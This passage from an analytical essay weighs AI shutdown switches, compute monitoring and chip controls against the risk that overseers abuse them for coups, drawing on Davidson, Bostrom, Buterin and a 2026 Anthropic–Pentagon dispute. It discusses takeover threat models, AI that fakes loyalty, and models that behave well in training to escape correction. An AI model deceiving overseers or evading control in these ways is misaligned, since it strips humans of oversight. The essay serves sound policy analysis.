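Davidson added that the total might need to be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the head of state. If each kind of coup had a 16 per cent chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29 per cent. This rough reasoning can support estimates from 10 to nearly 30 per cent, so a designer should treat Davidson's figure as a starting point and try other values.

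The chance of abuse would also depend on the country. Davidson thinks the danger is greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already has much of the power that a coup would give him. An international off switch might have overseers in several countries with very different risks.

A designer should also avoid counting the same disaster in both the estimate of abuse and the estimate of misaligned takeover. Forethought points out, for example, that plotters might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal, succeed for a while and then lose power to the AI.

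In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the danger were constant, that would be about 0.05 per cent per decade. Caplan's outcome is much narrower than Davidson's, since a dictator could rule only the United States, or could rule for forty years instead of a thousand. Caplan was also not thinking about advanced AI as a tool for dictators. In the same post, he doubted that AI was a greater threat to his life than air travel.

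Caplan's argument is nonetheless more relevant to designers than his number. He worried that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats. His argument is about the risk that protective measures add, and it applies most directly to a single worldwide body with power over all advanced AI, and much less to a company's off switch for its own agents.

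### What past abuses can tell a designer

No large AI control system has a record spanning decades, so a designer might look at how often governments become more authoritarian. The V-Dem Institute collects ratings from thousands of experts on democracy in each country. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries as moving towards autocracy in 2025, nearly a quarter of the total. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, uses a different method and found declines in 54 countries that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*.

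Coups are much rarer in the countries that matter most for AI. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that democracies rarely decline all the way into dictatorship.

| Event | How often | Why it is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| A country becomes more autocratic (V-Dem) | 44 countries in 2025, 12 in 2005 | Mixes declines in democracies such as Italy and Britain with worsening dictatorships |
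| A country becomes more democratic (V-Dem) | 18 countries in 2025, 27 in 2005 | The improvement may not last |
| Political rights and civil liberties deteriorate (Freedom House) | 54 countries in 2025, while 35 improved | Many declines are far smaller than a seizure of power |
| A coup takes place in a mature democracy | Almost never | Past plotters needed human soldiers |

None of these counts measures how often governments abuse control infrastructure. V-Dem's may be the most relevant, because a rich democracy is more likely to face elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time than a military coup. But the figures depend on expert judgement, and V-Dem recalculates all of them each year, so even the number for 2005 can change. Many declines also reverse, and ten of the 18 countries that became more democratic in 2025 were recovering from an earlier one.

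Mature democracies have had almost no coups, which Forethought attributes to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced those soldiers, that cause would be gone, and the past rarity of coups would be weak evidence about the future risk.

The United States would oversee much of the proposed infrastructure. Nord and colleagues conclude that the country is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years, though they find its elections largely unaffected so far. The sharpest decline was in Congress's power to restrain the president, which is relevant to any design that relies on Congress to notice and stop abuse.

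For a monitoring system, the best comparison might be the share of searches in an existing surveillance programme that inspectors judged improper. This would show how often ordinary officials break the rules, but it would leave out any abuse the inspectors missed. It also would not measure how much harm each search did, and a hundred officials looking up their neighbours could do less political damage than one search ordered by a president.

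### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides more direct evidence of how a government may treat an AI supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon began demanding permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, saying that Claude was not safe enough for either.

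On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, but the Pentagon did not write the memo justifying the designation until March 2.

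In that memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. Some of these concerns are reasonable. An army cannot easily rely on a tool that its maker might switch off, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the designation on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

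Two courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government had largely abandoned its claim about backdoors. The court also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security, and on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

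On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found that Hegseth had broken neither that law nor the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive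 in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is strong evidence that an American government will put heavy pressure on an AI company to change its rules, but weaker evidence of abuse, because the courts disagree about whether the government acted lawfully. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would help an aspiring dictator, but nothing in the California court's account suggests that the Pentagon wanted them for a coup. The government used threats and its power as a customer, not a shutdown switch or a chip register.

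In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. An overseer who abused a shutdown system would probably claim an emergency too, and courts might be just as reluctant to intervene.

Anthropic's inability to switch off its models also helped it in California. If a safety law required developers to keep a remote off switch for every copy of their models, including those on military systems, Michael's argument would become much stronger. The government could then say that national security required it to control the developer, or at least the switch, so a measure that gives power to a company may end up giving it to the state.

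### Do abusers need new infrastructure?

Sceptics of the added risk can point out that governments already have the powers people fear. A government can raid a data centre, arrest its owners, cancel contracts or ban exports. The June order against Anthropic required only existing export law. If a president who wanted to abuse AI companies would succeed anyway, a new shutdown switch would not increase the danger.

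An oversight measure could even make a coup less likely. Davidson thinks the current checks on AI companies and the executive are so poor that a carefully designed system could improve on them. He notes that monitoring large uses of compute could catch both a misaligned AI and a company insider preparing a coup. Such monitoring could therefore lower the overall risk of a coup, provided that the people receiving the information were not part of the plot.

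But the Pentagon dispute also shows the limits of existing powers. Anthropic sued instead of giving in, won in one court, and by mid-April was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. If Hegseth had been able to stop every chip that Anthropic rented, the company might have had to choose between accepting his terms that afternoon and going out of business. A later court ruling in its favor might have come too late to matter.

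Older powers also tend to require more people. To close several data centres by force, a government needs lawyers, police and technicians, any of whom might object, delay or talk to a journalist. A remote switch might need only a few officials. Needing more people doesn't always slow a government down much, since federal agencies dropped Claude within days of a presidential post on social media. But ending a software contract is a much smaller request than helping to shut down the opposition's computers before an election.

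Existing powers are also weaker abroad. American police cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia, but a signal could reach the chips inside it. The claim that a new measure adds little to existing powers is therefore much more convincing for a domestic reporting rule than for an off switch in exported chips.

### Calculating the added risk

A designer can make a rough estimate by multiplying two numbers. One is the chance that, at some point in the life of the measure, its overseer will be willing to abuse it to gain lasting illegitimate power. The other is the chance that the infrastructure would be decisive, meaning that this overseer would succeed with it but fail without it. If the chances are 20 and 10 per cent, the added risk is 2 percentage points:

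0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

These figures are only illustrations. The 20 per cent covers the whole life of the measure, so it may be easier to estimate one government at a time. If three governments will control a switch over twelve years and each has a 7 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it, the chance that at least one will be willing is about 20 per cent. The calculation should also include the chance that a well-meaning overseer is captured by people who are willing to abuse the switch.

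The 10 per cent is how much the infrastructure raises a willing overseer's chance of success. If that chance were 15 per cent without the infrastructure and 25 per cent with it, the total chance of lasting abuse would rise from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, the same 2 points.

This simple version assumes that the infrastructure does not change anyone's intentions. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and a switch could be part of that opportunity. If the switch raised the chance of a willing overseer from 20 to 24 per cent, the total chance of abuse would be 6 per cent (0.24 × 0.25), and the added risk would be 3 percentage points instead of 2.

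The answer varies widely with the two main estimates, as this table of added risk in percentage points shows.

| Chance of a willing overseer | Decisive 2% of the time | Decisive 10% of the time | Decisive 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 4 | 10 |

Designers can affect how useful the infrastructure would be to a bad government, though they have little influence over who will govern in ten years. If they cut the chance that the infrastructure is decisive for such a government from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the added risk falls by four fifths, however likely a bad government is.

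Comparing the result with an estimate of the general risk can also expose mistakes. If someone accepts Davidson's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of a coup in the United States without the measure, and then calculates that the measure adds 10 percentage points, they are claiming that it would double the risk. That might be true of a switch in every chip under one person's control, but it would be very hard to believe of a rule requiring data centres to report their largest customers.

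## Putting the two risks on one scale

A control measure is worth having when the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. With the estimates from the last two sections, a designer can write this as a rule:

e × pM × LM > d × LA + C

On the left, pM is the chance of a misaligned takeover over the period the measure would last, if nobody adopts it, e is the share of that chance the measure removes, and LM is how bad a takeover would be. On the right, d is how much the measure raises the chance of lasting abuse, and LA is how bad that abuse would be. C covers everything else, such as equipment, lost privacy and shutdowns ordered by mistake.

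There is no natural unit for comparing extinction with dictatorship, but the rule can be applied without one. If the other downsides are small, only the ratio of LA to LM matters, so it is enough to estimate that lasting abuse would be, for example, half as bad as a takeover.

### The most abuse risk a designer can accept

Take the illustrative shutdown switch that prevents 21 per cent of takeovers. If the chance of takeover is 10 per cent, the switch removes 2.1 percentage points of risk. When abuse and takeover are equally bad and other costs are negligible, the designer can accept up to 2.1 points of added abuse risk. In general, the limit is

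e × pM × LM ÷ LA

and it moves a great deal with the designer's views, as this table of limits in percentage points shows.

| Chance of takeover without the switch | Abuse a tenth as bad | Equally bad | Abuse twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 21 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 63 | 6.3 | 3.15 |
| 50% | No limit | 10.5 | 5.25 |

The "no limit" entry is 105 points, so someone with those views should build the switch even if it made lasting abuse certain. This implication is a good reason to examine those views carefully.

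Suppose the added risk is 2 percentage points, as in the earlier example with a 20 per cent chance of a willing overseer and a switch that is decisive 10 per cent of the time. If the chance of takeover is 10 per cent and the two losses are equal, the switch reduces the total expected loss, but a small change in any one input would make it increase the loss instead.

| Input | Value used | The switch stops paying when it is |
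|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 10% | below about 9.5% |
| Share of takeovers prevented | 21% | below 20% |
| Added risk of lasting abuse | 2 points | above 2.1 points |
| Badness of abuse relative to takeover | 1 | above 1.05 |
| Other costs | 0 | above a thousandth of the loss from a takeover |

Nobody knows any of these numbers to within 5 per cent, so on these figures the switch is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If most takeovers would come from skilled systems, so that the switch prevents only 9 per cent of them, it is worth having only when the chance of takeover is above about 22 per cent. If instead the designer makes the switch less useful to a bad government, so that it is decisive 2 per cent of the time rather than 10, the added risk falls to 0.4 points. The original switch would then be worth having at any chance of takeover above 1.9 per cent, and the version that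 stops only 9 per cent of takeovers at any chance above 4.4 per cent. Redesigning the switch therefore helps more than arguing about whether the chance of takeover is 5 per cent or 15, because after the redesign both versions are worth having at either figure.

Other drawbacks, such as expensive hardware and mistaken shutdowns, rarely decide the question for anyone who expects a takeover to kill everybody. A one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than those drawbacks would probably cause. The drawbacks matter more to someone who thinks people would survive a takeover.

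### Would a human tyrant be worse than an AI?

The badness ratio affects the verdict as much as either probability, and people disagree about whether it is above or below 1. Many who worry about rogue AI assume that a human ruler would be less bad. Tom Davidson, whose 10 per cent coup estimate appeared earlier, argues the opposite in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

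Davidson first compares averages, and expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers, by contrast, reward their models for being honest and kind, and can watch a model's behaviour much more closely than anyone can watch a growing child's.

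However, the right comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a human who would, since a typical AI or human would not. This comparison makes the AI look worse, partly because a takeover would show that its training had failed, and partly because we know less about the values of future AI than about human values. That uncertainty means a wider range of possible values, which makes terrible ones more likely.

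A made-up example shows how much the spread of values can matter. Humans and AIs are scored out of 100 on their values, and only those scoring below 30 would seize power. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while AI scores follow one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. Although the AIs have better values on average, those that would seize power have an average score of about 14, compared with about 26 for the humans who would.

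Davidson thinks this overstates the problem. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to teach an AI that restraint but still teach it to care about people. He also doubts that its goals would be truly alien, because AI systems learn many of the same concepts humans use.

Davidson then applies the same test to humans. Those who grab absolute power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some are sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might destroy things people value, but it would have no reason to torment anyone. He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would probably avoid huge blunders that a human ruler might make, although a ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid them too. However, many tyrants are cruel because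 they fear losing power, and a completely secure ruler would have less to fear.

Davidson only leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, and he raises a serious doubt about his own argument, which extrapolates from models whose training rewarded good character. Future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward speed, efficiency and success. An AI shaped mainly by those rewards might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people.

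### Objections to Davidson's view

Evidence about how models behave is mixed. A reader's comment on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, an earlier version of the essay, collects experiments in which language models played simple economic games. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for humans. In another experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. These models are old and the games had no real stakes, so a model may behave differently when it can take over data centres.

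Several LessWrong readers commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised the deeper objection that a capable AI with other goals would still behave well during training, because good behaviour earns reward and avoids correction. Its kindness would then reveal little about its goals. One reader concluded that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard. The badness ratio then depends on how hard alignment is, as does the chance of an AI takeover. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely because alignment is hard should usually also think it would be worse.

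Another objection is that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI might kill everyone as a side effect. Even a vain dictator needs people to admire or fear him. The counterargument is that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, while a ruler with machines for soldiers, workers and even companions might not need anyone.

Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it have debated what such a ruler would do. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, Herd argues that most people wish others more good than ill, and that rulers become cruel mainly through competing for power. He thinks someone with unlimited wealth and no rivals could afford to be generous, and might become a better person over time. He still puts the chance of a horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to end up in control.

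On the other side, cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese appallingly. His behavior depended on how much power his subjects had over him. Rulers also like to be obeyed, so they would probably choose an AI that flattered them over one that gave them honest moral advice. cousin_it's argument seems a better guide than Herd's hopeful psychology, because we have a long record of unaccountable rulers and no record of rulers who felt completely safe. But Herd is right that the record comes from rulers who had much to fear.

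For the calculation, the small chance of a monster matters most. Suppose 95 per cent of rulers would cause a tenth of the loss from an AI takeover, and 5 per cent would cause five times that loss through deliberate cruelty on a vast scale. The average is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.345

so the designer could accept about 6 points of added abuse risk instead of 2.1. If the monsters were 10 per cent of rulers and caused ten times the loss, the average would be 1.09 and the limit would fall to 1.9 points. The switch with 2 points of added risk would no longer pay, even though nine rulers in ten would still be fairly mild. It is therefore misleading to estimate LA by picturing an ordinary dictator.

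### How long would the damage last?

Human extinction is permanent, while a tyranny might end when people overthrow the tyrant or he dies. But Hadshar gives reasons why a regime backed by AI could last much longer than past dictatorships. A dictator could stop relying on workers and soldiers who might turn against him, and AI systems could carry on his policies after his death. If he ruled the whole world, there would also be no foreign power to defeat him.

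An AI takeover might not cause extinction, and the AI might even treat people well, but they would have little chance of regaining control. So abuse by human overseers is probably easier to reverse, though how much easier depends on how far the dictator has automated the state.

How long a tyranny lasts can change the verdict more than how cruel it is. Suppose only the next thousand years matter, and a tyranny destroys all the value of the years it lasts. A tyranny that falls after 50 years does 5 per cent as much damage as extinction, and the designer could accept 42 percentage points of added abuse risk. If it also has a one in four chance of never falling, the expected damage rises to about 29 per cent and the limit drops to about 7 points. Someone who cares only about the next hundred years would count the 50-year tyranny as half as bad as extinction.

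Davidson compares an AI that rules the world with a human who does, but a switch in American data centres might help someone become dictator of only one country. That would be a smaller loss unless the dictator could use American AI to dominate everyone else. A designer who uses a worldwide badness ratio should therefore estimate the chance of worldwide abuse, not of a coup in one state.

### Could a coup make a rogue AI less likely?

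The calculation so far treats the two disasters as separate, but a successful coup might reduce the risk of AI takeover by ending the race between AI companies, which is one of the main reasons developers take risks. Suppose a coup would destroy 10 per cent of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of AI takeover is 20 per cent, a coup that eliminated that risk would reduce the expected loss from 20 per cent of the future's value to 10 per cent. On that reasoning, a designer should welcome the abuse that safeguards are meant to prevent.

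This reasoning is seriously flawed because coups would not happen in a random sample of possible futures. Plotters can succeed with AI only if it obeys them and then leaves them in charge, which suggests that alignment was going fairly well. If the chance of AI takeover in those futures was really 5 per cent, the coup loses 10 per cent of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5 per cent.

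Coup plotters would also have to take risks with AI. They would train systems to hide their loyalties and pass inspections, rush them into the army, and follow plans that no outsider had checked. Few people could be trusted to monitor the AI, because most would oppose the coup. The AI might only be pretending to be loyal to the plotters. A coup would also not end competition with other countries, unless the plotters' country were far enough ahead to stop them.

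Hadshar notes, however, that a sole developer would have no competitor pressing it to neglect safety, and that a single ruling power would remove the danger of war between great powers. But the struggle to become that power could make everyone more reckless, and Hadshar considers the net effect on other AI risks unclear. Designers should therefore not assume that a coup would partly protect against rogue AI unless they have a specific reason to think so.

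### When AI that obeys is easier to abuse

Alignment also links the two risks more generally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses humans at practically every intellectual task. An AGI whose goals differ from its makers' may take over to pursue its own goals, while one that does what its makers want gives them a tool powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A misaligned AGI would be of little use to a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it to carry out a long plan.

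They then argue that this is a tradeoff, not a true dilemma, because its strength depends on whom the AI serves and how developers align it. An AI aligned with everyone's interests would refuse to help one group subdue another. An AI with a fixed set of good goals is harder to misuse than one that adopts whatever its operator currently wants, but it is also more likely to become misaligned as people's goals change. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making the AI reliable enough to misuse, or it might make serious misuse possible while leaving the danger of takeover in place.

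Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques probably make misuse easier in practice. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful, but it can also train the model to help with something terrible. Developers can use representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make the model more honest or less power-seeking, but also to make it less honest. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, makes the AI easier to stop but also easier to redirect. Research on robustness is more promising because it aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals.

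Who can exploit a technique depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to talk it out of its rules, but changing its internal activity requires access to its weights. Open weights give everyone that access, which makes misuse and unsafe deployment more likely. They also allow independent safety research and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect reducing one of the two risks to increase the other in at least some realistic cases.

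In the break-even rule, pM and d are therefore likely to move in opposite directions. If alignment goes badly, the chance of takeover might be 30 per cent, but AI would be so unreliable that the switch would rarely decide whether a plot succeeds, and the added abuse risk might be 0.6 points. The switch would then remove 6.3 points of takeover risk and clearly be worth having if the two losses are equally bad. If alignment goes well, the chance of takeover might be 4 per cent, but obedient AI would let an overseer make much better use of the switch, and the added abuse risk might be 4 points. The switch would then remove only 0.84 points of takeover risk and do more harm than good. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore justify repealing a measure that deserves support today.

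Some measures reduce one risk without raising the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". Their candidates include easing the race between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and know-your-customer checks. They also think social measures affect misuse more than sudden takeover, since laws and institutions cannot restrain an AI that is already powerful enough to ignore them. Their list is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the label can hide important details. For example, a know-your-customer rule that sends records to a prosecutor who answers to the president is not a uniform improvement, because it raises the risk of abuse.

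### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Philosophers had weighed surveillance against catastrophe before the current generation of AI. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been hopeless, and even a tiny number of people willing to destroy cities could have caused a catastrophe.

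The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a grave crime, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate. People also have very diverse motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

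Bostrom thinks near-total surveillance may be the only general protection against a weapon that any individual could build. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

He also warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system on standby creates a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on. But waiting for a threat to appear before building the system may not work either, since construction would take years and the warning might come only days before the disaster.

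Bostrom points out that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Suppose that, without preparation, there is a 30 per cent chance that a crisis leads to a hasty system, and a 20 per cent chance that such a system would end in tyranny. The overall risk of tyranny by this route is 6 per cent. If a careful system carried a 4 per cent risk and made the hasty one unnecessary, it would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and d in the break-even rule would be negative. The argument depends on the careful system really replacing the hasty one. If a frightened government would remove the careful system's safeguards, building it early makes matters worse.

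Bostrom reaches no overall verdict. He argues only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions how likely that is, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is weaker for rogue AI, which could be dangerous without any human wanting a disaster. But the surveillance Bostrom describes is also poorly suited to detecting rogue AI, because it monitors people's hands and surroundings, not programs running in a data centre.

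### Could strict chip controls do more harm than good?

People who want to slow AI down often present a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a short wait for the benefits. Critics of strict controls on chips reply that this ignores the danger posed by the people who would enforce the wait. Whoever decided which computing was allowed anywhere in the world would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much would depend on the chips. Creating such a regime while democracies are weakening would be especially dangerous. The critics fear a permanent dictatorship that could cause enough suffering to be worse than extinction.

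Uranium, which governments already track closely, is a weak comparison for AI chips, though defenders of strict controls often make it. Uranium has only two major uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. Chips are useful for almost everything, so if there is no way to single out the dangerous uses, controlling chips means intruding on all the others.

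This criticism is strongest against the most severe proposals. Some of the same critics accept export controls and know-your-customer rules, and the break-even rule shows how that can be consistent. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 per cent and lasting abuse would be twice as bad as takeover, so each point of abuse risk counts double. A customer-reporting rule that prevents 3 per cent of takeovers and adds 0.1 points of abuse risk passes, because it lowers takeover risk by 0.3 points and the added abuse risk counts as only 0.2. A worldwide licensing regime that prevents 60 per cent of takeovers and adds 5 points of abuse risk fails, because it lowers takeover risk by 6 points but the added abuse risk counts as 10. Both would pass if abuse and takeover were equally bad.

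Supporters of strict controls can challenge these numbers by putting the chance of takeover much higher. At 20 per cent, the licensing regime would pass even if abuse were twice as bad. Supporters can also cite Bostrom's argument that a government will impose harsher controls in a hurry if nobody has prepared milder ones, or they can doubt that freedom would survive without controls. Herd expects that if everyone had AI able to create superweapons, only pervasive surveillance could prevent disaster, so power would be concentrated anyway.

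The critics have shown that the case for strict controls is incomplete without an estimate of d, but they haven't shown that d is large. A controller of all the world's chips would be exceptionally powerful, but the rule depends on the chance that this power becomes illegitimate and lasting. The critics offer only a personal judgement that this is probably the greater danger.

### Where the calculation breaks down

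The break-even rule treats the badness of a takeover as fixed, but a safety measure can change it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails, so that the eventual failure does more harm. The illustrative switch reduces the chance of takeover from 10 per cent to 7.9. That benefit would disappear if people trusted the switch enough to deploy stronger AI, and this made a takeover 27 per cent worse. The argument assumes that AI will eventually fail whatever anyone does, which many safety researchers would dispute. But designers have reason to worry even if failure is only possible and safety measures only sometimes lead people to deploy stronger AI.

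*Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* argues that preventing one catastrophe is worth less if others are likely to follow. If a pandemic or a nuclear war will probably end civilisation within a century, there is less future for a rogue AI or a tyrant to ruin. This lowers both LM and LA, so their ratio may hardly change. But the switch's other downsides stay the same, so a switch that was narrowly justified before may no longer be.

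Very large losses cause a different problem. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any shutdown switch with the slightest chance of preventing it passes, however much it raises the risk of tyranny. If they treat permanent torture as infinitely bad too, both sides of the rule are infinite and cannot be compared. Even when the losses are finite, a tiny chance of an enormous one can outweigh everything the designer knows about the measure. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation without the most extreme outcomes and see whether the conclusion changes.

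The rule also leaves out who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. A switch run by one country might protect everybody from rogue AI while exposing foreigners to an overseer they cannot vote out. When the losses are simply added up, this risk counts the same as one that citizens accept for themselves. Someone who believes that governments should never build the tools of dictatorship, even for a good purpose, will reject the switch whatever the total.

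Finally, the inputs may be too uncertain for an average to be informative. If plausible values for the chance of takeover run from 1 to 50 per cent, and the two losses are equally bad, the acceptable added risk runs from 0.21 to 10.5 percentage points. An estimated added risk of 2 points falls well inside that range. Averaging the extremes would give a definite answer, but it would depend mostly on how much weight the designer gave to each. The designer may do better to choose by regret, preferring the measure whose worst mistake does the least harm.

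## The case for spreading power instead of building central controls

The break-even rule compares having a central control with not having one. Some people think it leaves out a better option, which is to make society harder to attack and keep powerful AI widely distributed, so that no central control is needed.

The best-known version of this idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead it in the right direction. He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and he developed it further in *d/acc* (2025).

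Buterin takes the risk of rogue AI seriously. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. He also takes seriously the fear that AI will create an inescapable totalitarian world government.

### A pandemic without a central authority

Buterin illustrates d/acc with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and a software update soon lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Cryptography lets people share their readings without revealing who they are. Most buildings already filter their air, and published instructions will let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The disease disappears within two months.

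Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice and infect 70 per cent fewer others, the average falls to 0.87:

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

Each round of infection is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. If only 40 per cent follow the advice, the average is 1.08 and the outbreak keeps growing. Nobody in this example has the power to lock down a city, but the defence depends on equipment that people installed years earlier and on their willingness to cooperate.

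### Why Buterin distrusts the centre

Buterin objects to central control mainly because central authorities are often the source of the danger. In *d/acc*, he uses Covid as an example, arguing that the pandemic may have begun with government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous, though this is disputed. He also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and blames compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates for a political backlash that could last decades. He expects militaries to be the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and notes that governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

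The Covid examples show that a central body can make a mistake on everyone's behalf, but most of them don't involve abuse of power, and they don't show that a decentralized response would have gone better. The point about militaries is more useful to a designer. A shutdown system that exempts the most dangerous developer does little to prevent a takeover but still gives the overseer power over everyone else.

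Buterin also thinks free institutions do best where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, so its people had less need for a powerful ruler to protect them. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. If he is right, better defences reduce the risks from both rogue AI and abusive overseers, because they make disasters rarer and give governments fewer excuses for emergency powers.

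This is why he rejects decentralized acceleration that neglects defence. Giving many people powerful AI might stop one faction from becoming dictators, but if attacking is easy, someone can still cause a catastrophe, or offer protection and then rule permanently. It also doesn't help if AI systems collectively overpower humans. He rejects centralized safety because it relies on the people in charge being both competent and good. He also opposes slowing technology down in general, because delay is harmful and whoever cheats gets ahead.

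### What if there isn't enough time?

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was the AI safety community's argument that d/acc takes too long. Secure software, clean air and rapid vaccines might be ready in fifty years. But if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them three years later, people will also have to slow down the dangerous work, using regulations that powerful people may resent.

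His first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In *d/acc* he conceded that he would support stronger measures if the danger were high and perhaps five years away. He would start with legal liability. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, using industrial AI chips that stop unless international bodies keep signing authorisations for them to run.

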